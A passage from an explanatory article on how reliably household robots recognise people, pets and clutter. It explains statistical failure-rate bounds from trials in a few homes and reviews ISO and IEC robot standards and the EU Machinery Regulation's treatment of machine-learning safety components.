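| 200 | 5 | 556 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Running more trials in the same 20 homes would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the formula levels off at $k/\rho$, which is 100 here, so the bound would never fall below 3%.

Suppose, for example, that the robot works perfectly in most homes but fails one time in five in the rest, perhaps those with a black dog and a dark rug. Fifty trials in such a home would almost certainly expose the problem, but the sample may not include one. Even if the robot works perfectly in all 20 homes tested, up to 14% of homes could still have the problem, and the average failure rate could be as high as 14% of one in five, or 2.8%. In that case, one owner in seven would see about two failures a day and the rest would see none.

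The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare. If failure rates instead varied smoothly between homes, following a beta distribution, the same clean record and correlation would give a bound of about 1.4%. A clean test can't show which pattern is right, because it contains no failures to compare between homes.

The 0.2 is also an assumption. The success rates of Gupta and colleagues' grasping robot in three rented homes suggest a correlation of only about 0.01. With that correlation, 20 homes with 50 trials each would be equivalent to about 670 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.45%. But three homes are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers used the same 20 objects in all three. Pets and laundry differ from home to home, so the correlation for recognising a cat in a pile of clothes is probably higher.

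### What standards require

No international standard in this area appears to test whether a robot can recognise people or pets in clutter. The closest safety standard is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014), which covers personal care robots. It concentrates on hazards to people but includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate". In June 2026, ISO listed the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was still current then.

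An earlier draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), would widen the standard to service robots but exclude cleaning robots already covered by certain electrical standards. It would also cover a robot with several uses if any of them is in scope, so a vacuum with an arm that tidies a room might be included. The draft has clauses on collisions, object sensing and autonomous decisions, but none of their headings refers to distinguishing people or animals from other objects. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions domestic animals, so pets may have less protection under the new edition than under the old one.

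A footnote in the draft says that designers who rely on certain older standards for body size and the speed at which people approach a machine have to consider whether the figures suit elderly people and children. The figures may not suit a crawling toddler, for example.

The main performance standard for robot vacuums, IEC/ASTM 62885-7 (2020, amended 2022), describes how to measure the cleaning performance of dry-cleaning robots. The International Electrotechnical Commission says it sets neither safety requirements nor minimum performance levels (IEC, 2020). A vacuum could do well on it and still drive over the child's drawing. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of a new version in February 2026 (*BS EN IEC/ASTM 62885-7 Surface cleaning appliances*, 2026).

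A broader IEC standard, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), adds test methods for obstacle avoidance and for the effects of lighting. Both would help identify robots that fail to detect a sock in dim light, but the standard's summary doesn't mention people or pets.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It is meant to protect people and, where appropriate, domestic animals. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and design it so that errors in its control logic don't lead to hazardous situations. The Regulation sets goals like these and leaves most of the detailed test methods to technical standards.

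The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body, not just the maker, has to check that certain machine learning products meet the requirements. Annex I of the regulation lists these products, which are safety components that rely on machine learning to keep people safe and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines that have such systems built in.

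It is unclear how far this applies in the home. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. An ordinary robot vacuum with Wi-Fi is probably excluded, but a robot with arms that folds laundry and puts toys away is harder to classify.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" either. Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also those whose training ends before then. Most recognition networks are of the second kind, so the rule would cover either very few of them or nearly all. Intertek suggests that the term covers more than many engineers assume, but the company sells testing and certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

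The last uncertainty is whether recognition counts as a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network seems to fit this definition if a robot's arm is strong enough to hurt a toddler and stops only because the network has labelled her "person". But if the arm is too weak to hurt anyone, or stops at the slightest touch, the label may not affect safety, and the maker could sell the robot without any independent check of how often it mistakes a child for laundry.
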